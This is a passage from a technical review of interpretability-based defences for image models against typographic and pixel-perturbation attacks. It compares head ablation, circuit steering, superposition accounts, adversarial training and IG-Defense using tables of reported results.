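Hufe and colleagues also applied the edit to WhyLesionCLIP, a model based on Large that classifies photographs of skin lesions. A word such as "benign" in the picture could make the model miss a cancer. The researchers built a new circuit using ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 lesion images that they sorted into benign and malignant. They then digitally added misleading diagnoses to the images in four datasets.

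| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 → 77.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 | 22.6 → 6.6 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 → 84.4 | 62.1 → 81.4 | 22.0 → 3.0 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 → 32.5 | 19.7 → 26.5 | 12.3 → 6.0 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 → 40.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 | 16.2 → 15.8 |

On the first three datasets, the edit recovered between half and six sevenths of the accuracy lost to the attack. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, attacked accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but clean accuracy also rose by 4.5, so the attack does almost as much damage to the edited model as to the original. The removed heads were evidently lowering accuracy on ordinary HAM10k images, and Hufe and colleagues do not explain why.

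The overall accuracies also don't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. An attacker who writes "benign" next to a melanoma wants the model to miss the cancer, and an evaluation of a defence for clinical use would need to report how often that happens separately.

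## Do better ways of choosing the circuit give better protection?

Dyslexify ranks attention heads by how much of their attention falls on text. Two methods from 2026 instead estimate what each head passes on, and on average they recover more of the accuracy lost to misleading words. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the model and on which run of Dyslexify is the baseline. Controls with randomly chosen heads, which Hufe and colleagues did not report, show that a lucky choice can come fairly close.

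### Why attention to text can mislead

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum over tokens:

$$o = \sum_j a_j\, f(x_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head computes from that token. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its vector is very short. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a text patch whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a patch of fruit whose vector has length 2. The text contributes 0.06 and the fruit 0.4. The typographic attention score would still be 0.75, so Dyslexify would rank this head near the top.

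Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in the language model BERT. Many heads gave large weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, but the vectors for those tokens were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. A head can therefore attend to separators when no other token is relevant, with little effect on its output. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so attention weights are less misleading there. Text patches in CLIP may behave more like ordinary words than like separators.

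We also can't tell from the length of a text patch's vector whether it represents the word. A long vector could represent the white paper behind the word instead.

### Scoring heads with random directions

Liu and colleagues, who reran Dyslexify in July 2026, also introduced their own method. They add a strip of text along one edge of each of 1,280 ImageNet photographs and examine the heads in the last fifth of the network's layers. For each head, they draw 16 random directions $u$ per dimension of its output space. Heads in the Base model have 64 dimensions, so each gets 1,024 directions.

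Let $v_j$ be the head's vector for token $j$. The strength of direction $u$ in the head's output is $F(u) = \sum_j a_j \langle v_j, u\rangle$. The method calculates how this strength would change if the class token paid slightly more attention to token $j$:

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = a_j\big(\langle v_j, u\rangle - F(u)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the raw attention score, before the head converts its scores into weights that sum to one. Extra attention to one token reduces attention to the others, so a token gets a positive value only if it carries more of $u$ than the head's weighted average.

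A head might give 0.6 of its attention to a text patch, 0.2 to a patch of fruit and 0.2 to the class token. If the text patch has a strength of 1 along some direction, the fruit 4 and the class token 0, then $F$ is 1.4. The text patch gets 0.6 × (1 − 1.4), or −0.24, and the fruit gets 0.2 × (4 − 1.4), or 0.52. In a second head with the same attention weights, the text has a strength of 4 and the fruit 1, so the text patch gets 0.84 and the fruit −0.32. Dyslexify would score both heads at 0.75, but only the second passes on more from the text than from the rest of the image.

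The method sets negative values to zero and averages the rest separately over the text patches and the other patches. The text attribution score is the text-patch average divided by the sum of both averages. Liu and colleagues average this score over all directions and images, then select heads that score more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. In those heads, they make the class token attend only to itself, which is the strongest setting of the reweighting Hufe and colleagues introduced.

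They compare the random directions to lottery tickets. If each direction has probability $p$ of isolating text, the chance that at least one of $K$ directions does so is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 0.5%, 919 directions would give a 99% chance. Searching within a single head should raise $p$, because fewer unrelated concepts interfere.

However, the final score averages over every direction, including those that don't represent text. For random directions, a patch's average positive value is proportional to $a_j\lVert v_j - o\rVert$, where $o$ is the head's output. The score therefore seems to measure mainly how much attention a patch gets, multiplied by how far its vector is from that output. This is close to the correction that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, and it can work even if no single direction represents text.

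The exact threshold matters little unless it is very strict. On the Huge model, a threshold of 0.5 standard deviations selected 24 heads, and accuracy on RTA-100, the largest collection of real attacks, rose from 53.4% to 75.9%. With a threshold of 1, which selected 15 heads, accuracy rose to 76.3%. With a threshold of 2, which selected only 4, it rose to 66.5%, more than half of the best gain, with no loss of clean accuracy. The whole selection takes less than a minute per model on one data-centre graphics card.

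### A dictionary for each head

In November 2026 the same team published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, which replaces the random directions with learned ones. The researchers trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a later activation instead of reconstructing its input:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big([W_1x_1, \dots, W_Hx_H] + b\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b'$$

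The vector $x_i$ is the output of head $i$, and $\hat{o}$ predicts what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream. Only the 128 largest entries of $z$ stay active. Each matrix $W_i$ receives the output of one head, so every learned feature belongs to exactly one head. Averaging over a head's features therefore gives a score for that head.

They use two scores. One is the text attribution score from July, with the learned features in place of random directions. The other, the Clarity Score, measures how alike the images are that activate a feature most strongly:

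$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are CLIP's vectors for the top $N$ images. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because it responds to similar pictures. A feature for writing scores low because it responds to product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which otherwise have little in common. In one layer of the Base model, a text feature scored 0.23 and an object feature 0.70. The method selects heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the layer's mean.

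The Clarity Score needs neither class labels nor images with added text, so a defender can use it without examples of the attack. But it is an indirect measure, because a feature that responds to a colour, or to nothing coherent, could score as low as one that responds to writing. Still, heads with lower clarity tended to have higher text attribution in all 29 late layers that the researchers examined across five models.

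### Muting a head only when it is unusually active

Dyslexify mutes the same heads for every image, including images without text. The November method has a variant with a gate, which decides separately for each head and image. It measures the length $\varphi_i(x)$ of the vector that head $i$ adds to the class token and mutes the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that length on images without added text. If a head normally adds a vector of length 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 1 mutes it whenever the length exceeds 2.5. The model has already computed this vector, so the check adds very little work.

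The researchers chose the threshold $\theta$ for each model by trying seven values on attacked images, so the gated version of the Clarity Score does need examples of an attack. In four of the ten combinations of model and score, the best threshold was only 0.25. If a head's activity on clean images followed a bell curve, it would exceed that threshold about 40% of the time, so the gate would still mute many heads on clean images.

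### Results in five models

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five OpenCLIP models. The last column uses the ImageNet photographs with AI-added signs and other lettering. All rows except the one for random directions come from the November comparison.

| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Added signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
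| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Random directions (July) | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
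| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Without the gate, both November scores do better than Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on every collection except PAINT, where Dyslexify does about as well. The largest gain is in the Huge model, where the Clarity Score raises accuracy on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues from 39.4% to 86.2%. The smaller models benefit less from the new scores. In Base, text attribution outperforms the rerun of Dyslexify by 0.7 to 3 points. In Large, Dyslexify does better on three of the four collections, with a 14-point lead on PAINT.

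Some of these differences come from the baseline, because the team's two reruns of Dyslexify disagree for some models. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, the edited Giant model scored 75.6% in July and 64.4% in November. The two small collections also differ slightly between rows. The percentages are consistent with 160 and 110 images for the November scores, but with 180 and 103 for Defense-Prefix and the Dyslexify rerun. The unedited models average 45.6% on the 160 photographs and 51.3% on the 180, so the smaller set appears harder, and the mismatch is unlikely to explain the new method's lead on these photographs.

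The learned features did not protect the models better than random directions. On RTA-100 and the added signs, where the unedited models have the same averages in both papers, random directions did slightly better than text attribution with learned features.

Clean accuracy fell by about 1 point on average with the Clarity Score and by 0.4 points with text attribution. Most of the Clarity Score's average drop came from bigG, which lost 3.3 points. The gate reduced bigG's loss to 0.4 points.

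Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. With the Clarity Score, the gate raises accuracy by 0.9 points on clean images and lowers it by 2.2 on RTA-100, so it improves overall accuracy if fewer than about 29% of images carry attacks like those in RTA-100. With text attribution, it raises clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points and lowers RTA-100 accuracy by 1.4, so the threshold drops to roughly 7%.

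### Twenty random sets of heads

As a control, the team muted twenty random sets of heads in each model, using the same method. Each set had the same number of heads as the set selected with the Clarity Score and came from the same late layers. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Clarity Score, attacked | Random average, attacked | Best random set, attacked | Clarity Score, clean | Random average, clean |
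|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| Large | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| Huge | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| Giant | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| bigG | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

If the Clarity Score carried no information, it would beat all twenty random sets on a given model about one time in 21. It beat them all on all five models, which is very strong evidence that it picks better heads than chance. The average random set also reduced clean accuracy far more than the set chosen by the Clarity Score.

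The Clarity Score's margin over the best random set is much smaller. In bigG it is 0.2 points, which is too small to separate the two, since the 95% confidence interval for the Clarity Score's gain runs from 11.6 to 14.1 points. Across the five models, the best random set achieved between 63% and 98% of the Clarity Score's gain. A defender with some attacked images could draw twenty random sets, keep the best one and get much of the protection without any theory of what the heads do. The researchers do not report how much those best sets reduce clean accuracy, and a set that stops attacks may still damage the model badly.

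Random sets can do so well partly because the late layers contain many of the heads that matter. Muting four well-chosen heads in the Huge model gave more than half of the best gain on RTA-100, so a random set may need to include only a few of the right ones. Text attribution did better than the Clarity Score in bigG, gaining 18.0 points on attacked images and losing 0.6 on clean ones. However, the random sets matched the size of the Clarity Score's selection, so they are not an exact control for text attribution.

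### Do the scores find the heads that matter?

The team also muted each late head on its own in Base and Huge, and measured how much this restored accuracy on attacked images. A good score should rank the heads in the same order as these effects. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Ranking | Base | Huge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | 0.71 | 0.40 |
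| Clarity Score, one dictionary for all heads | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Text attribution | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text attribution, one dictionary for all heads | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gradient attribution without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

In Base, the top quarter of heads by Clarity Score included 83% of the heads in the top quarter by measured effect. In Huge it included only 46%, compared with about 25% for a random ranking. Yet muting the selected heads helped Huge most. Redundancy may explain part of this, since heads that back each other up look unimportant when the researchers mute them one at a time.

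Someone who only wants a defence may not need to train a dictionary. The method in the last row of the table ranks heads by the share of their gradient attribution that falls on text. It uses no dictionary, yet its ranking matches the measured effects about as well as the best dictionary score, as *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* acknowledges. The researchers did not mute the heads that this ranking selects, so its effect on accuracy under attack is unknown, but the July results with random directions also suggest that protection doesn't require a trained dictionary.

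The dictionaries also let a person look at what a head responds to, and they make the Clarity Score possible, which needs no added text. Separate dictionaries matter for that score because with a single dictionary for all heads, most features mix several heads, and the correlation in Huge falls to 0.12.

Both scores can also fail in ways that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. When the researchers added words from a five-word list to the images used for scoring, the Clarity Score's correlation with the measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in Base and from 0.28 to zero in Huge. CLIP places images that share a word close together, so text features looked as coherent as object features. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without language, avoided the problem.

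For text attribution, the team replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes and got a similar ranking of heads, with a correlation of 0.98 in Base and 0.79 in Huge. The selected heads seem to respond to the appearance of writing, even when it doesn't spell anything. In Base, a solid or blank border predicted the measured effects about as well as real words did (0.55 versus 0.57), so some of that model's "text heads" may attend to borders, where the method places its text. In Huge, borders without writing predicted the effects poorly.

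### Removing a direction instead of a head

Muting a head also discards whatever it carries besides text, so two groups have tried to remove only the text.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried this with learned features in the last layer of a Base model. They set 495 of the 49,152 features to zero, choosing those that were more active on photographs with added words than on the originals, and others that pointed in similar directions. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

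Defense-Prefix reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections, so the feature edit was no better overall. A defender can use both at once, because Defense-Prefix changes the labels' vectors and the feature edit changes the image's vector. Together they reached 73%, 67% and 88%, so on the last collection each evidently corrected errors that the other missed.

Żukowska and colleagues remove a direction only along the edges of a circuit. Starting from the circuit that Vi-CD finds for a misleading word, they take each component that sends information along it, scale its activations to length 1 and average the difference between images with the word and the same images without it. This gives a direction $v$ for each position in the image. When the model processes a new image, they change the component's output $h$ to

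$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The coefficient $c$ measures how much of $v$ the output contains, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

For example, an output might have two coordinates, the first for text and the second for fruit. If $h = (3, 2)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $c$ is 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(0, 2)$, which removes the text and keeps the fruit. Muting the head would have given $(0, 0)$. If $h$ is $(-1, 2)$ instead, $c$ is negative, so the output does not change. Without ReLU, the edit would have raised the text coordinate from −1 to 0.

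The edit works this cleanly only if $v$ represents only text. Suppose the estimated direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. For an apple with no text on it, $h$ might be $(0, 2)$, which gives $c = 1.2$ and a result of $(-0.96, 1.28)$. The edit has removed 36% of the fruit signal from an unattacked image.

Żukowska and colleagues tested the edit on a Base version of OpenCLIP with all 1,000 ImageNet labels and three ways of adding text. The results are percentages averaged over the attack words.

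| Added text | Attack success rate | Accuracy on attacked images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The fall in attack success from 39.1% to 2.8% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers report results at the strength $\alpha$ that reduces attack success by 90%. Stopping the model from giving the attacker's answer does not always restore the right one, and the edit also reduced clean accuracy. With one large word, the edit recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. With words along the border, it recovered less than half and lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points.

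The test also favoured the defender, because the researchers built circuits for 13 words that had worked well as attacks, using images that carried those words. They do not report whether a circuit found with "orange" would stop an attack that uses "church". The edit may also depend on where the text appeared in the example images, because each image position has its own direction.

Steering along an equal number of random edges, again as a control, reduced accuracy about as much but lowered attack success far less. Strong steering along edges outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, made attacks more successful. Steering along only the circuit edges that end in early layers weakened the attack considerably. This fits with Dyslexify's finding that the word reaches the class token late, since the patch tokens can carry the word before then. But it also means that both of the Liu team's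 methods, which search only the last fifth of the layers, may miss an earlier place to intervene.

The same researchers also steered the model on RoCOCO, the benchmark of captions with danger-related words. The misleading text is in the captions, not the image, so the edit removes weapon-related directions from the image's representation. This makes the image match the altered captions less well. Circuits for "revolver" and "rifle" lowered the rate at which altered captions ranked among the top matches to 5.69% and 4.86%, about as much as the "assault rifle" circuit did. For these circuits too, random edges gave about 40% of the improvement.

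The edited models ranked the correct caption first in 42.0% to 43.5% of cases, up from 40.4% before editing. Editing random edges also raised this figure, to between 41.5% and 42.0%, so part of the improvement is unrelated to weapons. Żukowska and colleagues found these circuits using photographs of real weapons, but they do not report whether the edited models can still match such photographs to their captions.

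## Does the approach work against small pixel changes?

Typographic attacks all put writing in the image, so a defender can look for the components that process writing. Pixel-perturbation attacks share no such content. PGD can push a photograph towards any wrong label, and it computes a new pattern of changes for each image. Removing a fixed circuit would stop these attacks only if they all affected the output through the same few components.

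Rajaram and colleagues tested their edit of CLIP only against text attacks. Żukowska and colleagues also tested theirs on pairs of easily confused classes, but they report no test on small pixel changes. The most direct evidence comes from a student project that looked for a common circuit and didn't find one.

### Patching an attacked GoogLeNet

Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a 2024 student report for a Stanford course, studied GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. They took 256 random ImageNet photographs and ran ten steps of PGD on each, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to zero. For each attacked photograph, they then patched one neuron, or channel, at a time with its activation from the unattacked photograph. They measured the result as

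$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the attacker's label. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original difference.

For each photograph, one neuron stood out, with an effect on average 0.20 above the mean for all neurons. Rathi and Yu report that these maximum effects were significantly above zero, but the largest of several thousand values nearly always is, so the size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. Across the 256 photographs, 184 different neurons stood out, about as many as 256 random draws from 365 equally likely neurons would give. More photographs would probably have added more neurons.

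When Rathi and Yu attacked a single photograph towards 256 different labels, they found 54 influential neurons. When they attacked 256 photographs towards a single label, they found 87. The choice of neuron therefore depends on both the image and the attacker's goal. The way a classifier computes its answer makes this unsurprising. In the final layer, each logit is a weighted sum of activations, so restoring neuron $i$ would change $d$ by

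$$\big(a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{attacked}}\big)\big(w_{i,\text{correct}} - w_{i,\text{target}}\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{i,k}$ its weight towards label $k$. The product is largest for a neuron that the attack changed a lot and that separates these two labels. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000 combinations of a correct and a target label, and different combinations favour different neurons. The formula is only approximate for earlier layers, but 254 of the 256 influential neurons were in layer 32 or later.

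With an effect of 0.20, restoring the neuron also reverses only a fifth of the attack's change to $d$. If $d$ is 10 on the original photograph and −10 on the attacked one, restoring the neuron raises it to −6, and the network still gives the attacker's answer.

Rathi and Yu next looked for circuits, using a version of the language-model search that Vi-CD also adapts. Most circuits had two or three neurons, and the largest had 11. The circuits again differed for each input. Patching a whole circuit had an average effect of 0.26. In one example, it changed the prediction from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.8% confidence, but Rathi and Yu don't report how often patching restored the right label.

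The small size of these circuits is weak evidence that the attacks are local. The search dropped every neuron with an effect below 0.1. The only mean effect per neuron that Rathi and Yu report is 0.002, so the search would miss an attack that works through thousands of slight changes. It may also miss neurons that matter only in combination. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined such interactions in language models. In 171 of 185 runs, patching both places at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible as patching one at a time.

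A complete list of influential neurons would not be enough for a defender to make this repair, because each patch uses an activation from the unattacked photograph. A defender who had that photograph could classify it directly. Rathi and Yu acknowledge the same problem with a related experiment, in which they altered each attacked image until its most influential neuron returned to its original value. Although this used the right neuron and value for every image, accuracy rose only from zero to 21.9%.

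A real defender would have to set neurons to zero or to an average, which Rathi and Yu did not try. Doing so could easily backfire. Many of these neurons probably matter because they support the correct label on the original photograph, and zeroing them would remove that support too.

The study used 256 images, one small network and one kind of attack, so it can't rule out a common circuit in other models. But it gives some reason to doubt that pixel attacks work through components a researcher can identify in advance. Two explanations of why pixel attacks exist help show whether the result should generalise.

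### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well on ordinary images but stop being reliable when the pixels change slightly. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A person would not notice it, but a network trained only for accuracy will tend to use it. An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

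*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises the experiment that provides the best-known evidence. Researchers alter images so that a network gives them a wrong label, then train a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels as the correct answers. For example, a dog image that the old network mistakes for a cat is labelled "cat" in training. The new network still classifies ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must contain something useful for recognising real cats.

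If this explanation is right, an attack works through components that also help the model classify ordinary images. A researcher might be able to find these components, but removing them would lower accuracy on ordinary images. Typographic attacks are different because a photograph of an apple gives the model all the evidence it needs without the word written on it.

### Many features in few dimensions

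The other explanation is superposition, the sharing of neurons between features that made the car circuit hard to follow in later layers. Suppose each feature has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, and the network's internal vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$\langle v_j, h\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

The sum is interference from other features whose directions overlap with $v_j$. It usually stays small because few features are active in any one image. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that ordinary images never produce, so that the interference adds up.

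A simple calculation shows why removing components would help little. Suppose $m$ features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change their activations by any amounts whose squares add up to at most 1. The best attack spreads the change evenly, and its effect on the target is

$$m \cdot 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.1\sqrt{m}$$

With 100 features, the effect is 1, ten times what the attacker could achieve through one feature alone. If the defender removes five features, the attacker can spread the same budget over the other 95 and still achieve an effect of 0.975. The defender would have to remove 75 of the 100 features to halve the effect.

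Removing neurons is also different from removing features, and it can make the overlap worse. For example, two features with directions $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-2)$ over three neurons are perpendicular, so they do not interfere. If a defender zeroes the third neuron, both directions become $(1,1,0)$ and the features become indistinguishable.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and adversarial attacks in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability in practical networks this explains.

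Gorton and Lewis extended the test with 100 features, 20 hidden neurons and a gradient-based attack. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. They also trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, to count its active features. In the network's last stage, an average of 126 features were active on ordinary images and 351 on images attacked with PGD, or 2.8 times as many. In earlier stages, the number rose by 10% to 40%.

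That suggests a much more diffuse process than the typographic circuits, which have 8 to 29 attention heads. Part of the increase may come from the autoencoder, which could spread an unfamiliar activation over many features. Gorton and Lewis had no way to directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not show that superposition causes the attacks there.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived what the best attack should look like. In a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix $W_e$ and scores class $c$ with a vector $w_c$, the strongest change that moves the answer from class $j$ to class $k$ is

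$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

PGD found attacks close to the predicted one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The formula depends on both $j$ and $k$, which fits Rathi and Yu's finding that the influential neuron depends on both the image and the target label.

The same structure appeared in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier, trained on small images. An attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship", as the overlaps between the class vectors predicted. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was 0.16, so this kind of overlap explains little about attacks on the wider network. Stevinson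 and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can also be vulnerable without it.

Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, lists several further explanations and notes that they don't exclude one another. Bereska also suggests finding the brittle circuits that make a model vulnerable and changing the architecture or training accordingly. If fragile features are the main cause of the vulnerability, this search could succeed, but fixing what it finds would reduce accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, no small set of components should account for most attacks, and the defender would need to separate the features, which ablation can't do.

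### What adversarial training achieves

Any edit has to compete with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and counts an image as correct only if none of them succeeds. On a scale of 0 to 255, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on the CIFAR datasets in the table and by up to 4 on ImageNet. The last column compares clean accuracy with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

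| Dataset | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.3% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. An undefended model's accuracy typically falls close to zero under attack. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), for example, an attack reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.1% to 0.6%.

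The loss in clean accuracy fits the idea that robust networks give up useful but fragile features. Elimadi (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026) observed this directly in a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of them. Dropping features also reduced superposition, so the two explanations may describe parts of the same process. However, Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones and scaled the attack to the size of the whole input. The attack could therefore easily overwhelm the weak features, which made this result almost certain.

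The evidence from ResNet18 is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found that a sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active features reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. They interpret this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where robust training has its effect. Despite the title, they fine-tuned on blurred and noisy images, not on images designed to exploit a network's weak points. They trained a separate Base-size transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs at each of three levels of blur and three levels of noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%.

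Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the class token after every layer to see where the improvement arose. The models with the best results began to give the correct class a higher probability in the middle-to-late layers. But when sparse autoencoders were trained on the second-to-last layer, the features for a corrupted image resembled those for the original about as closely before fine-tuning as after it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamentally different features, though they compared features at only one layer.

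These results identify a range of layers for a circuit editor to examine, but no specific components to remove. Training on blur also hardly helped with noise, and vice versa. If even these two simple corruptions require different changes, a single edit is unlikely to protect against every pattern that PGD can produce. Training on PGD images might affect other layers, which this experiment could not test.

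### Masking neurons by class

IG-Defense, from *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024), is the closest thing to a successful circuit edit against pixel attacks. It builds on adversarial training. For each image, it keeps the neurons that matter most for the class the image seems to belong to and masks the others, rather than removing a fixed circuit.

Kulkarni and Weng compared neuron activity before and after PGD attacks on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. In successful attacks, the neurons most important to the correct class became 33% less active on average, and those most important to the wrong class became 33% more active. Other neurons changed by less than 1% on average. They reasoned that masking the wrong class's neurons would block this shift.

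They rank neurons in either of two ways. The leave-one-out ranking masks each neuron in turn and measures how much the logit of each class falls. For a layer of 512 neurons this takes about 28 minutes. The other ranking uses CLIP to compare the images that activate a neuron with the name of each class, and takes about two minutes. The defence then works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the image and run the network once to get a provisional answer.
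2. Look up the top neurons for that answer, usually 50 of the 512 or 640 in the second-to-last layer.
3. Run the network again on the image without the added noise, masking all the other neurons in that layer.

In the formula for the second run, a soft weighting replaces the lookup:

$$\hat{y}' = h\big(M\hat{y} \cdot A(x)\big)$$

$A(x)$ holds the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network. Each column of the matrix $M$ marks one class's important neurons with ones, and $\hat{y}$ contains the provisional class probabilities. Kulkarni and Weng sharpen this distribution so that nearly all the probability goes to one class.

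The mask keeps the neurons that support the provisional answer even if that answer is wrong, so an attacker can defeat the mask by making the first run produce a wrong answer. The noise makes this harder because a slight random change can undo an attack that barely succeeded.

Kulkarni and Weng report improvements of up to 3.4 percentage points against white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, and up to 3.8 points against black-box attacks, which see only its outputs. For adaptive attacks they report 1.5 points, described as a maximum in one place and an average in another, but their tables show gains between 0.6 and 3.0 points. On ImageNet, the leave-one-out ranking raised the better of two models from 34.6% to 35.5% accuracy under attack, without reducing clean accuracy.

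Every defended model had already gone through adversarial training, so the experiments don't show that masking could protect an ordinary network, where the first run would almost always give the attacker's answer.

### How much of the gain survives

Kulkarni and Weng tested the parts of the defence separately on one CIFAR-10 model, using the CLIP-based ranking. The last column of the table counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks. Three attacks target the defended network, and the other six alter images to fool the original network, then use those images on the defended one.

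| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise, no mask | 84.93% | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Noise and random masks | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Ranked masks, no noise | 85.09% | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| Noise and ranked masks | 84.98% | 60.26% | 57.46% |

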